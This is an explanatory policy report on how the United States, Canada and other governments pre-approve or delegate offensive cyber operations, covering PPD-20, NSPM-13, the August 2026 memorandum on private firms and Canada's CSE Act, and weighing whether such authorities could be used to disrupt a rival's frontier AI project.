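# Pre-approved offensive cyber authorities as a template for rapid response to foreign AI projects

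## What is a pre-approved cyber authority, and why consider one for foreign AI projects?

A pre-approved cyber authority, also called a standing authority, is permission that a president or minister gives in advance for a class of operations against foreign computer systems. Lower-ranking officials or officers can then carry out each operation without seeking a new decision. The United States moved towards this approach in 2018, amid concern about Russian interference in American elections, when President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), a secret order that lets the defense secretary approve some operations that used to go to the White House. Some strategists now argue that states should be ready to disrupt a rival's most advanced AI project. A government that wanted to do so within weeks might have to decide beforehand who may give the order.

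### Attack, spying and defence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a directive, known as PPD-20, that President Obama issued in 2012. It too was secret until Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. The White House sorted cyber activities by consent and purpose. Network defence is work done to protect a system by its owner, or by others with the owner's consent. Spying, or "cyber collection", means entering a system without permission, mainly to gather intelligence, while trying to stay unnoticed. An offensive cyber operation is meant to disrupt, degrade, manipulate or destroy computers, the information on them, or the equipment they control, outside the government's own networks.

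PPD-20 also had a category for operations that affect other people's systems in order to stop an attack or an imminent threat. The White House counted these as defensive. Such an operation may be technically identical to an offensive one and differ only in its purpose. A foreign laboratory training an AI model is not ordinarily attacking anyone, so an operation to stop the training would be offensive by this definition, unless a government was willing to call the training itself an imminent threat.

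The word "offensive" suggests more violence than most of these operations involve. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the military definition, which includes projecting power "by the application of force". In international law, however, "use of force" means a level of harm that states may not inflict without a justification such as self-defence. The vast majority of military cyber operations stay below that level, according to Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, in *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations* (2020). Their effects can also be indirect. In one of Ney's examples, American forces in Iraq in 2017 used cyber and space capabilities to disrupt communications at an enemy's main command post. The enemy moved to backup sites that the Americans had not known about, which exposed those sites to conventional air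 and ground strikes.

### Access and effect

Before a military unit can shut down a server, it needs hidden access to that server or to something that controls it, and getting that access is often the slow part. In PPD-20, a 2012 presidential directive, the White House acknowledged that offensive operations could strike with little or no warning, but that preparing them might take "considerable time and effort" if access and tools for the particular target did not already exist. The directive therefore told the government to identify important targets in advance and keep capabilities ready.

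In *What Do the Trump Administration's Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, Borghard and Lonergan explain the difficulty by comparing cyber weapons with a bomber. A bomber can hit many different targets in much the same way. A cyberattack on a dam or an air defence system typically needs access and custom-built tools specific to that target, and someone has to maintain the access for as long as it might be needed. When leaders decide to act, the access and tools they have may not fit the target they most want to hit.

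Access also makes it hard to tell spying from attack. Intelligence collection under PPD-20 included gathering information for future operations, so a foothold gained for espionage could later be used for disruption. A system's owner who discovers an intruder cannot be sure which of the two the intruder intended.

A government can approve access to a target system separately from the effect it will cause there. Pentagon lawyers already treat the two as distinct when they review a plan: Ney lists how the unit will get into the system as one question and what it will do there as another. A president could approve access months or years in advance and decide on the effect only when it is needed. Approving access grants much less power than approving disruption, but it still carries risk, because the target may find the foothold and draw its own conclusions about why it is there.

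### Three ways to approve an operation

Suppose a criminal gang abroad rents servers, uses them to lock up hospitals' computers, and demands a ransom. A military cyber unit has access to the servers and could take them offline.

The government might decide each case at the top. The unit writes a plan and other departments comment on it. The diplomats worry about the country where the servers are, and the intelligence agencies would rather keep reading the gang's messages. Then the president decides. Two weeks later the gang rents new servers and the process starts again. American practice before 2018 was something like this. The Day's *Trump gives the military more latitude to use offensive cyber tools* describes a process, led by the National Security Council, in which agencies vetted a proposed operation and the president had final approval. Aaron Hughes, a former Pentagon official, complained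 in the article that "there was always pushback", even on operations that the military thought benign. Christopher Painter, who had coordinated cyber policy at the State Department, replied in effect that the pushback had a purpose, because an operation can spoil intelligence collection, a criminal investigation or a diplomatic relationship.

Delegation to a named official shortens the approval process. The president gives the defense secretary the power to approve operations against the gang, so each plan no longer has to go to the president. A senior official still reads each plan and can refuse it.

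Under a standing approval, the president, or the secretary with delegated power, approves all operations that fit a description before any specific operation is planned. The description might cover taking down servers in certain countries that a particular gang uses to attack hospitals, provided that nobody else's systems are harmed. When the gang moves to new servers, the unit checks them against the description, acts the same day and reports afterwards. The unit can act faster, but the senior official knows less about each case, having approved the description without seeing the servers.

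Delegation and standing approval are easy to confuse, and governments often combine them. NSPM-13 is primarily a delegation to the secretary of defense. In Ney's official wording, it "allows for the delegation of well-defined authorities to the Secretary of Defense" for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. A commander's freedom to act comes from what the secretary has approved and ordered, though commentators have sometimes written as if the president had handed the power straight to the military. Borghard and Lonergan, for instance, discuss the risk of "devolving authority to the combatant commander".

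A 2019 reporting rule, in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, roughly shows how the steps fit together. The secretary must tell the armed services committees of Congress about powers that the president delegates, and then about each "concept of operations" that the secretary approves under those powers. The notice has to describe the activities, the military objectives, the countries where they may take place and the secretary's orders. One such plan can cover many individual actions. A delegated authority probably becomes a standing one when the secretary approves a plan of this kind. The public cannot check this because the precise details of the framework remain classified, as Chesney (2020) notes in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*.

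Standing approvals vary widely in scope. Standing orders cover most defence of the military's own networks, but action in foreign networks needs separate authority, according to The Lightning Press' *Cyberspace Operations*, an extract from a military handbook. PPD-20 included a narrow standing approval for emergencies. The defense secretary could act without the president against an imminent threat or ongoing attack if there was no time to ask, but only if the action was meant to be nonlethal, went no further than the threat required, and was unlikely to have grave consequences. Which targets an approval excludes can matter as much as how many it covers. In August 2026 the White House allowed vetted American companies to conduct offensive operations against foreign criminal groups, but not against state-directed hackers, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US memo lets private firms run offensive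 cyber operations*. That approval would cover the gang in the example but not a foreign government's laboratory.

*President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (Lin, 2022) argues that policy should identify the few cyber operations with strategic significance and require the president's approval only for those. Lin compares cyber operations with nuclear weapons. For some years the commander of North American air defence held delegated authority to use nuclear weapons against Soviet bombers attacking the United States. Most people now regard such delegation as a bad idea, because using a nuclear weapon means trading off national objectives against one another at the risk of a far wider war, and that choice belongs to the highest elected officials. Cyber attackers can to a considerable degree choose the size of the effect, from barely noticeable upwards, so Lin concludes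 that requiring the president's approval for every operation makes little sense. On this test, taking down a gang's servers would be easy to delegate. Disrupting the leading AI project of a nuclear-armed rival looks like one of the few strategically significant operations, and anyone who wants to approve it in advance has to explain why speed outweighs the case for reserving the decision to the president.

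### Why a rival's AI project might leave little time

The explanation usually starts with what an AI lead could become. A frontier AI project is an effort by a company or a state to build AI at least as capable as any that exists, and its lead is how far ahead of its nearest rival it is, measured in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, argues that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would speed up every later military invention. Its sole possessor might find ways to track a rival's nuclear submarines or shoot down its missiles, leaving the rival unable to strike back. The paper compares the possible imbalance to that between the Conquistadors and the Aztecs. It also warns that a state in a hurry might lose control of its own AI, which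 would endanger everybody.

The need to decide within weeks comes from a further premise, that AI will speed up AI research. Suppose that one project is three months ahead of another, and that at some level of capability AI does so much of the research that progress becomes ten times as fast (an illustrative figure). In the three months before the follower reaches that level, the leader does as much research as would have taken thirty months at the old pace, so its lead in capability is multiplied by the speed-up. If a government spends six weeks of that period deciding how to respond, the rival makes more than a year's progress at the old pace. If the speed-up itself grows as the AI improves, the gap widens faster still. The best reason for deciding in advance is that the months in which a response would matter most could be over before an ordinary deliberation ends.

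The weak point in this argument is the multiplier, meaning how much AI would speed up research. Research involves training runs and experiments as well as thinking and programming, and these take time and scarce chips. Suppose that half of a research programme's time goes on experiments that AI cannot shorten. Even if everything else became instantaneous, the programme would go only twice as fast. If those experiments take a quarter of the time, the limit is four times. At a speed-up of two, a three-month lead is worth six months of research at the original pace, which is a real advantage but hardly a decisive one. A state would also need time to turn more capable AI into power, because it would still have to build, test and deploy the weapons its AI designs. Those who expect a fast takeoff answer that AI would also choose better experiments and learn more from each one, so the time spent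 on experiments would shrink too. They may be right, but this is an empirical question, and the case for acting quickly depends heavily on the answer.

Another gap in the argument is that even a very fast AI takeoff would not show that waiting for approval is what slows a government down. Hughes complained about delays to operations that the military considered benign. A president would probably take up the case of a rival on the verge of decisive superiority at once, and can decide in an afternoon. Advance approval would help most if warning came very late, if the departments could not agree, or if the opportunity to use existing access to a target lasted only hours. Borghard and Lonergan see a further benefit in writing standing rules for cyber forces, because doing so makes a government plan ahead, build the right tools and staff, and argue out its objections before a crisis. However,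 Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the mere pursuit of a breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes", and a standing authority would make it easier to act on that temptation.

A standing authority against foreign AI projects raises two separate questions. The first is whether it would make action fast enough, which depends on access, warning and available forces as well as on approval. In September 2026, eight years after the 2018 changes, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber policy, Katie Sutton, said of cyber options that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The second is how much oversight would be lost when the people who would normally question an operation have approved only a description of it, or have not seen even that. NSPM-13 was in force for more than a year before Congress saw it, according to MeriTalk's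 *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for it, was more confident after reading it that the necessary checks were in place.

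## How did US approval of offensive cyber operations change in 2018, and since?

NSPM-13 is still secret, but the leaked text of PPD-20 is public, so the best way to work out what changed in 2018 is to start with PPD-20's rules, which the Trump administration wanted to loosen.

### What the president had to approve under PPD-20

Under the old process, PPD-20 required "specific Presidential approval" for any cyber operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences". It defined these as loss of life, significant damage to property, serious economic impact on the United States, serious harm to American foreign policy, or "significant responsive actions against the United States", meaning retaliation. This rule was narrower than descriptions of the president having the final word suggest, since they make it sound as if every offensive operation needed his approval.

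The tests for retaliation and diplomatic harm were political, so an operation that broke nothing and hurt nobody could still need the president's approval because Moscow might retaliate. The rule covered spying as well as disruption, if the spying was likely to have consequences on that scale. The head of the department that would run the operation judged whether the consequences were likely to be significant, so a defense secretary who thought a plan mild could, on paper, keep it from going to the president.

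A separate rule on consent covered many more operations. The government needed the consent of any country where it expected to cause effects, and of any country hosting the computers it used to cause them. A hostile government will not agree to the sabotage of its own networks. PPD-20 allowed offensive operations without consent in only two cases, both involving the president. The operation could form part of a military action that the president had approved and the defense secretary had ordered. Or the president could grant an exception, on the recommendation of the Deputies Committee (the second-ranking officials of the national security departments), if the need met "a high threshold". Only defensive operations in self-defence could go ahead without consent and with notice afterwards. Nearly every offensive operation against an unwilling state therefore had to go to the president, whether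 or not anyone expected serious consequences.

The consent rule also protected uninvolved countries. If Russian hackers rented a server in the Netherlands, an American operation against that server would normally have needed Dutch agreement. Cases like this became the main point of dispute between the Pentagon and the State Department after 2018.

Other departments had several chances to object. Planners had to coordinate with the State, Justice and Homeland Security departments, the intelligence agencies, and the CIA's station chief in the country concerned. A working group handled policy questions first, and unresolved questions went to an interagency committee, then to the deputies, and then to cabinet members. Officials had to weigh the intelligence an operation might gain or lose, the effect on the internet's stability, and the risks of retaliation and of setting a precedent for other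 states. The White House set deadlines for the plans and reports that the directive required from departments, but none for deciding on an operation.

### The room PPD-20 left for acting quickly

PPD-20 gave the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and the CIA director six months to report on the scope of a target plan, which the president would then approve. The plan had to identify foreign systems against which the United States should keep offensive capabilities ready, propose the circumstances in which it might use them, and estimate the resources required. A government that followed these instructions would have chosen potential targets well before a crisis and considered when to strike them, but it would still have needed a fresh decision to strike.

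PPD-20's "Emergency Cyber Action" clause gave standing approval for emergencies, letting the defense secretary skip that decision under strict conditions. It covered only defensive operations. The United States had to be acting in self-defence, to prevent either imminent loss of life or damage "with enduring national impact" to essential government functions, critical infrastructure or the missions of American forces. Network defence and law enforcement had to be inadequate or too slow. The secretary had to coordinate with other departments where practicable, and report to the president as soon as feasible.

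The 2012 emergency clause also had a less obvious limit. Even in a dire emergency, the secretary could act alone only if the action was unlikely to have significant consequences, so the clause did not cover operations that needed the president's approval under the main rule. It waived only approvals required for other reasons, for instance because the operation would cause effects inside the United States.

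Some provisions that commentators seldom mention matter more to the history of standing approval. The White House told departments to write criteria and procedures for responding to persistent malicious cyber activity, which the president would approve once and the departments would then apply. It wanted policy decisions to be broad enough to guide later proposals "with the same operational and risk parameters", so that one decision could settle several cases. In an annex, it asked for a framework of "roles and levels of delegation" for both defensive and offensive operations, with a progress report due in six months.

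The Obama administration had already outlined much of the process for approving operations by class. Nobody outside government knows how far the departments got in implementing it. Judging by the complaints of the officials who took over in 2017, they did not get far enough to make much difference.

### The fight over the new memorandum

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser when the administration completed NSPM-13, described the negotiations in his memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*. CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities* quotes the main passage. Bolton called the interagency process "frozen solid". By his account, Homeland Security, the intelligence agencies and several other parts of the government were all trying to keep their control over military cyber operations. The Pentagon rejected supervision even by the White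 House, and its "all or nothing" bargaining angered the other departments. Bolton also wrote that many at the CIA envied the military's new authority, and he attributed their envy to an old and "almost existential" tension between the two institutions.

Bolton had promoted NSPM-13 and later said that reversing it would put the country at grave risk, so he is not a neutral witness. But he blames his allies at the Pentagon as well as his opponents, and people on the other side of the argument confirm part of his account. Christopher Painter, from the Obama State Department, accepted that decisions were sometimes slower than the Pentagon liked, but thought the delay was sometimes the Pentagon's fault. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Obama's White House, also conceded some slowness but denied that it was excessive. He said that an ally's faster pace did not prove that pace was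 right, since the ally had weighed its risks differently.

Nobody in this dispute denies that the old process was slow, but they disagree about why, and the cause affects how much delegation can help. Moving the decision to the Pentagon would help if other departments were obstructing finished plans. But if the Pentagon was bringing poor or unready plans, the move would only remove the people who noticed. Tom Bossert, Trump's first homeland security adviser, suggested a cause that is nobody's fault: acting on intelligence can expose its source, and agencies with different jobs disagree about when to break a foreign system and when to keep spying on it. A new approval process can change who settles that conflict but cannot eliminate it.

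### What is known about NSPM-13's terms

Officials have put very little on the record. The fullest official description is still Ney's sentence about delegating "well-defined authorities" for "time-sensitive" operations.

Chesney noticed the words "time-sensitive" because he knew of no earlier public statement that timing mattered. If the phrase is a real condition, the secretary has less discretion than outsiders had supposed, and an operation that can wait would still need White House approval. Chesney did not insist on this reading. Ney might have been describing only part of the framework, and the public does not know how strictly the government interprets the phrase. An official who wanted to use the delegation against a foreign AI project could readily argue that the operation was time-sensitive, since the case for acting within weeks is that the opportunity is about to close.

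CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* (May 2022) cites two former officials on how NSPM-13 works. Gary Corn, formerly the chief lawyer at Cyber Command, the military's main cyber force, said the memorandum let the Pentagon decide on certain operations without returning to the White House each time, but that the Pentagon still reviewed every proposed operation for compliance with the law. Sean Plankey, who had worked at Cyber Command and in Trump's White House, said people commonly mistake the memorandum for a power to act unilaterally. He said it contains "checks and balances" but did not describe them.

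The government has never published the delegation's best-known term. According to press reports based on unnamed people familiar with the policy, the delegation covers actions below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic impacts. Chesney quotes this wording and treats it as established. It is plausible and fits what officials have said since.

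If the reported wording is accurate and complete, the 2018 threshold keeps PPD-20's criteria of death, destruction and economic damage but drops retaliation and harm to foreign policy. That would matter more than the change of approver. For example, an operation might corrupt data in a rival government's computing centre without injuring anyone or damaging the buildings or machines. The likelihood of retaliation was enough to require the president's approval under PPD-20, but it might not be under the reported 2018 threshold.

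Other limits may well cover such a case. "Well-defined authorities" suggests a list of permitted purposes, adversaries or places, and the secretary's plans have to name the countries where operations may occur. But the public cannot see any such list, how the government defines a time-sensitive operation, how far down the chain of command the secretary may pass the power, or what happens when another department objects. Congress waited more than a year for the text. Another classified memorandum, NSPM-21, has reportedly amended it, and nobody has said publicly what the amendment did.

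| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president, for operations likely to have significant consequences and for nearly all offensive operations without the host country's consent | The defense secretary, for "well-defined" kinds of time-sensitive military operation (official) |
| Harm that requires the president's decision | Death, serious damage to property or the US economy, significant retaliation, serious harm to foreign policy | Use of force, death, destruction or significant economic impact (unnamed sources) |
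| Consent of affected countries | Required, unless the president makes an exception or the United States acts in self-defence | No requirement is known; the State Department could do little to notify them (press reports) |
| Role of other departments | Coordination during planning, with disputes rising to cabinet level | A brief presentation at the start of an operation (press reports); unspecified "checks and balances" (former official) |
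| Acting when there is no time to ask | Small, nonlethal, defensive actions in an emergency | Apparently a main purpose of the delegation |
| Text | Leaked in full | Classified |

### The attempt to take some of it back

President Biden's National Security Council began reviewing NSPM-13 in early 2022. One person who had heard about the review's aims told CyberScoop that the delegation was unprecedented, because outside combat a commander is supposed to check with the White House before using any weapon. The old nuclear delegation to the commander of North American air defence is consistent with this, since it applied to Soviet bombers already attacking. On this view, the 2018 policy was new because it delegated attacks in peacetime. A defender of NSPM-13 could reply that most cyber operations do far less harm than any weapon a commander would normally have to ask about.

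Most of the dispute concerned third-party notification, or whether to tell an uninvolved and possibly unaware country before American forces go into, for example, a harmful Russian server on its territory. Under PPD-20 the default was to ask that country's permission, but by 2022 the departments were arguing only about whether to notify it and who should decide.

The State Department wanted a larger say. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that many allies, the French above all, disliked what they saw as American readiness to operate across foreign networks without due care. They feared that an operation on their territory would drag them into someone else's confrontation. The Pentagon's supporters answered that consultation slows operations and risks leaks. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, warned Congress that significant changes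 could affect what his forces needed to do. Corn objected to any step that required a new White House decision in each case, because that would defeat the purpose of delegating, but he did not object to notification itself.

Daniel proposed a system between the two regimes, in which review would become broader and more senior as an operation carries more diplomatic risk, does more damage, or is more likely to set a precedent that other countries will claim as a right. This resembles Herbert Lin's proposal to reserve only strategically significant operations for the president, but it uses a sliding scale instead of a single cut-off. It also brings back the political tests that appear to have been dropped in 2018. Sabotaging a foreign AI project would rank high on the scale even if it did little damage, because some of the countries watching might like to do the same to American laboratories.

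In May 2022 CyberScoop's sources said the departments had agreed to let the State Department monitor notifications more closely and comment on them. Bargaining continued, and by November the Pentagon had largely won, according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*, helped by Cyber Command's reputation for moving quickly against Russian operations after the invasion of Ukraine. A senior official said that, as concessions, the Pentagon would have to send the White House details of its operation plans well in advance, and agencies worried about an operation could use a "documented dispute resolution process".

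Neither concession would restore the old requirement for approval. Advance notice gives White House staff time to stop an operation, but only if someone spots a problem and raises it. The effect also depends on what each notice covers. If the Pentagon can submit one plan that covers many actions, the rule delays the first action but hardly slows the rest. If each action needs its own notice well in advance, the Pentagon can't exploit an opening that lasts a few hours. The official spoke of plans, which suggests that one notice can cover many actions, but the wording is secret.

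It is unclear whether Biden signed the revision. CyberScoop corrected its story on 18 November 2022 to say that the memorandum had gone to the president for review but had not yet been signed, and nobody in government appears to have confirmed a signature since. A second official said at the time that the administration had not changed its approach to offensive operations or its ability to use them, which could be true whether or not Biden signed. The 2022 changes are therefore best treated as terms that White House staff had settled but that may not have taken effect.

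### The second Trump administration's strategies

Officials still wanted to change NSPM-13 in 2025. At a Senate hearing on 6 May (Defense One, *Could striking first in cyber be new Pentagon policy?*, 2025), Katie Sutton, then the nominee for her current Pentagon post, said that the 2018 memorandum and the related law that treats cyber operations as a traditional military activity needed to be re-evaluated. The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to 'revaluate' offensive cyber guardrails* reported that she wanted to make sure the military could respond to the increasing speed of cyberattacks and deal with the effects of AI. The memorandum was designed for speed, but it already looked too slow, or at least out of date, to Sutton, who had been advising Cyber Command.

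In December 2025, four unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW that the White House would re-examine NSPM-13 after releasing its new cyber strategy (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*). They said it also planned to reconsider two defensive documents, one on responding to major attacks at home and one on protecting critical infrastructure, but warned that the plans might change. One person familiar with the administration's thinking spoke of wanting to "take off the kid gloves" inside agencies that already had legal authority to hack. That need not involve new authority, because a president can increase the number of operations under the same rules by approving more of them or by choosing a defense secretary who will.

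The Trump administration published its cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. At five pages, it is much shorter than its predecessors (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026, *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*). Its first section, "Shape Adversary Behavior", commits the government to using its full range of cyber capabilities to defeat adversaries before they get into American networks. It also promises incentives for private companies to "identify and disrupt adversary networks". The strategy warns that the United States will not confine its responses "to the 'cyber' realm" (quoted in GovConWire).

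The strategy grants no new authority. Cooper and colleagues note that it stops short of authorising companies to attack anyone. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) says it is unclear whether the administration will ask Congress for new powers. The administration did not release the promised action plan with the strategy. According to the report, the strategy presents AI as a technology that Americans should lead in and other countries should buy from them. Its summary of the strategy does not suggest that foreign AI development might be a target.

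The budget was a firmer sign of intent than the strategy. Cooper and colleagues report that the administration had obtained $1 billion for offensive cyber operations while cutting about $1.2 billion from civilian cyber defence. They also cite reports that it planned to update NSPM-13 but had not yet done so.

The Pentagon was working on its own strategy, its first since 2023. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* reported that three people expected its publication in early September 2026, but no public copy appears to have followed. From what Sutton told Congress, the plan would integrate cyber operations with the rest of warfare, seek an advantage over adversaries and reorganise the cyber forces. For example, planners would consider an airstrike on an enemy together with a tool that disrupts its communications.

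That would change how often commanders consider cyber operations more than who approves them. When a cyber operation is part of a larger campaign, the president's order for the campaign may already cover it. PPD-20 also let commanders use cyber operations specified in a military action that the president had approved. The delegation in NSPM-13 matters most outside such campaigns. Sutton said in September that cyber tools give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict", as Otto reported. A peacetime operation against a rival's AI project would fall below that level, provided that the rival also saw it that way.

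### The August 2026 memorandum on private companies

The administration created one new offensive cyber authority in 2026, and most of its terms are public. On 12 August, Trump signed a memorandum that lets selected American companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) confirms that date. The White House published the text as *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which shows how an administration writes a delegated cyber authority when it expects the public to read it.

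Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, may each approve operations by their own department's personnel after coordinating with the other. They may not approve an operation with a "Critical Outcome", meaning one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The companies can gather threat information from private customers and public agencies and propose operations, but the directors must review every proposal and approve it in writing before the company acts.

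The president no longer decides each case, but someone else still has to, because this arrangement delegates approval without granting it in advance. If a ransomware gang moves to new servers that a company's written approval does not already cover, the company cannot check them against a general description and go ahead the same day. The White House has tried to reduce the delay with standard templates for proposals and an instruction to automate parts of the process where the law allows.

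A group qualifies as a target if it commits cyber-enabled crime against the American government, Americans or American interests, and is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under one's direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. Hackers who steal for themselves therefore still qualify if they occasionally work for a security service. The presumption spares officials from having to prove a group's independence before each operation, but it raises the chance that a company will attack people whom a foreign government regards as its own.

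A foreign AI company doing ordinary business would not qualify. Read literally, the text might cover a company that broke into an American laboratory to steal a model, if no government wholly directed the company. Nothing in the text suggests it was written with such a case in mind.

A company that finds it has hit an American person or a computer in the United States must stop, limit the harm to privacy, and notify the programme's managers, who must tell the Justice Department. The government may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company loses if it breaks its contract. The directors must report on the programme to two White House officials within 180 days and then every year, but the memorandum does not mention Congress.

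Much of the August memorandum's vocabulary comes from PPD-20. Its definitions of a cyber effect (anything from manipulation to destruction) and of spying (access without permission and "with the intent to remain undetected") are nearly the same. But PPD-20 listed retaliation and damage to foreign policy among the consequences that only the president could accept, while the memorandum's corresponding category, a Critical Outcome, covers only physical harm or reaching the legal threshold of force. That narrower scope is close to the reported terms of NSPM-13. The memorandum is evidence, though not proof, that the narrower idea of a serious consequence has become normal for delegated cyber operations.

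The published text also does not require the consent of the country where the servers are. Officials must, however, coordinate with the State Department and comply with America's international obligations. A classified annex governs the details of that coordination and the choice of targets, so it could contain a consent rule.

It is unclear whether the programme will do much. The memorandum gave the two directors 60 days, until 11 October, to write its procedures, and the Justice Department was still working through the rules on 9 September, according to DiMolfetta's *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (2026). CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the memorandum lacks details that will "make or break" the effort. Bailey, in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies able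 to operate at scale will take on poorly defined legal and operational risks.

One of those risks is that contractors may not be exempt from the main American law against hacking. The law exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but Cooper and colleagues noted in March that no court had decided whether the exemption extends to contractors. The White House seems to have had this in mind when it insisted that the government control every operation.

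### Where NSPM-13 stands now

NSPM-13 is probably still in force. Sutton said in 2025 that it needed changing, and reports in December 2025 and March 2026 described a plan to revise it, but no result has become public. In September 2026 Sutton traced the Pentagon's current posture to 2018, but by Otto's account she was referring to the military's authority to treat cyber operations as a traditional military activity. That authority also rests on a statute, so her remark would be true even if the White House had since rewritten the memorandum.

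The name NSPM-13 is now confusing because the second Trump administration restarted the numbering of its national security memoranda at one. It had reached NSPM-12 by June 2026, so a newer, unrelated NSPM-13 could exist alongside the 2018 one. The August 2026 memorandum is an obvious candidate for the number, but its published text carries none, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, calls it only a National Security Presidential Memorandum. Anything written before the summer of 2026 about the Pentagon's powers under NSPM-13 must mean the 2018 document. In later writing, the subject is a better guide than the number to which memorandum is meant. The 2018 memorandum delegates military operations to the defense secretary, while the August 2026 one gives Justice and Homeland Security officials power over operations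 against criminals.

NSPM-13 may have changed at least twice since 2018, through NSPM-21 and through the revision prepared for Biden, so even the most careful accounts of it may be out of date. A president could add foreign AI projects to it with another classified memorandum. The defense secretary would have to tell the armed services committees about the newly delegated power, but the public might not find out for years.

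## How do other governments approve cyber operations in advance?

The text of NSPM-13 is secret, but Canada, Britain and Japan set their rules for approving cyber operations in published laws. An independent Canadian agency has also examined the approvals that ministers signed and reported on how broad they were. Canadian and British ministers can approve a class of operations months before anyone plans a particular one. Japan comes closer to deciding case by case, and its law covers only computers that attackers are using.

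### Canada: two ministers, one year

The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) is Canada's agency for intercepting foreign communications. It gained the power to run its own cyber operations in August 2019, when the Government of Canada's *Communications Security Establishment Act* (2019) came into force. Under the Act, defensive operations help to protect federal networks and other systems that the defence minister designates as important. Active operations "degrade, disrupt, influence, respond to, or interfere with" the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign people, states or organisations, as they relate to international affairs, defence or security. The Act does not require the target of an active operation to have attacked Canada or anyone else.

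The defence minister must personally authorise both kinds of operation, on a written application from the head of CSE. The minister must consult the foreign minister about defensive operations. For active operations, the foreign minister must consent or have made the request. The *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* calls this a "two-key" system. The foreign minister can consent orally, including by telephone, as long as written confirmation follows.

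Before signing, the defence minister must have reasonable grounds to believe that the activities are proportionate and that CSE could not reasonably achieve the objective by other means. The Act also bars CSE from killing or injuring anyone, whether on purpose or through criminal negligence, and from trying to obstruct justice or democracy. CSE may not direct operations at Canadians, or at people or infrastructure in Canada. These fixed limits do not cover damage to property or to a foreign economy, which are among the harms that reportedly put an operation outside the NSPM-13 delegation, so in Canada such harms matter only when the minister judges whether the activities are proportionate.

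An authorisation lasts up to a year and can cover "classes of activities" as well as particular ones. The Government of Canada lets the minister extend an authorisation for spying by a further year, but not one for cyber operations, so Communications Security Establishment Canada (CSE) has to apply for a new one each time. In the year to March 2026, CSE held three authorisations for active operations and one for defensive operations. It says that each has specific objectives but may support several operations. CSE appears to run all the foreign cyber operations in its own mandate under these four standing authorities. The armed forces get separate authority from the government or Cabinet for operations within a military mission, according to testimony on openparliament.ca.

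Once an authorisation exists, officials approve the individual operations. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, an independent watchdog, describes the steps in its first review of the new powers, *Communications Security Establishment’s Governance of Active and Defensive Cyber Operations*. A group of CSE directors considers the plan and can refer it to a more senior group. Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, has five business days to assess the risk to foreign policy, but its assessment is only advisory. A director signs the last planning document, though CSE told the reviewers that it might delegate this to a manager. An operation that fits an existing authorisation could therefore plausibly go ahead within a week or two of CSE finishing the plan, without either minister seeing it.

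In Canada, nobody outside the executive has to approve a cyber operation beforehand. The Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, must approve the Communications Security Establishment's authorisations for foreign spying and network defence before they take effect, and approved all nine of them in 2025–26. The four authorisations for cyber operations, which allow actions such as wiping a foreign gang's servers, did not go to the commissioner.

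The commissioner's approval makes sense as a protection for privacy, since spying abroad can sweep up Canadians' communications. Disruption puts foreign relations at greater risk, and for that the Act relies on the foreign minister. The Act's emergency procedure, which allows a five-day authorisation without the commissioner's approval, does not extend to cyber operations because they never need that approval. If the two ministers agree, they can authorise an operation as soon as CSE has written the application.

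The checks after an operation are slower. CSE must report the outcome to the defence minister within 90 days after an authorisation expires, and the minister must send NSIRA a copy. If CSE carried out an operation in the first month of a year-long authorisation, the statutory report could come more than a year later. The minister reduced this delay in the first authorisations by requiring quarterly reports. NSIRA can also open a review, and has done so twice.

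### How broad the Canadian approvals were

NSIRA examined the first two authorisations, one active and one defensive, which ran until August 2020. Neither was specific to an operation. The permitted activities included interfering with "elements of the global information infrastructure", which NSIRA thought could cover nearly any activity in cyberspace. The authorisations typically identified the target only as a "foreign actor".

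CSE's applications to the minister gave more detail than the authorisations, including techniques and examples of what it might do. But only the authorisation is binding, and it left out the examples. In the letter of consent, the foreign minister took comfort from the "carefully defined" classes of activity, but NSIRA thought they were not defined carefully enough for ministers to understand what they were allowing.

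The reviewers also found no agreed distinction between an active operation and a defensive one that CSE launches before an attack. This matters because the foreign minister must consent to an active operation but need only be consulted on a defensive one. Sabotage of a foreign AI project would be hard to classify as defensive, because CSE says a defensive operation requires evidence of a threat to a federal institution or a designated system.

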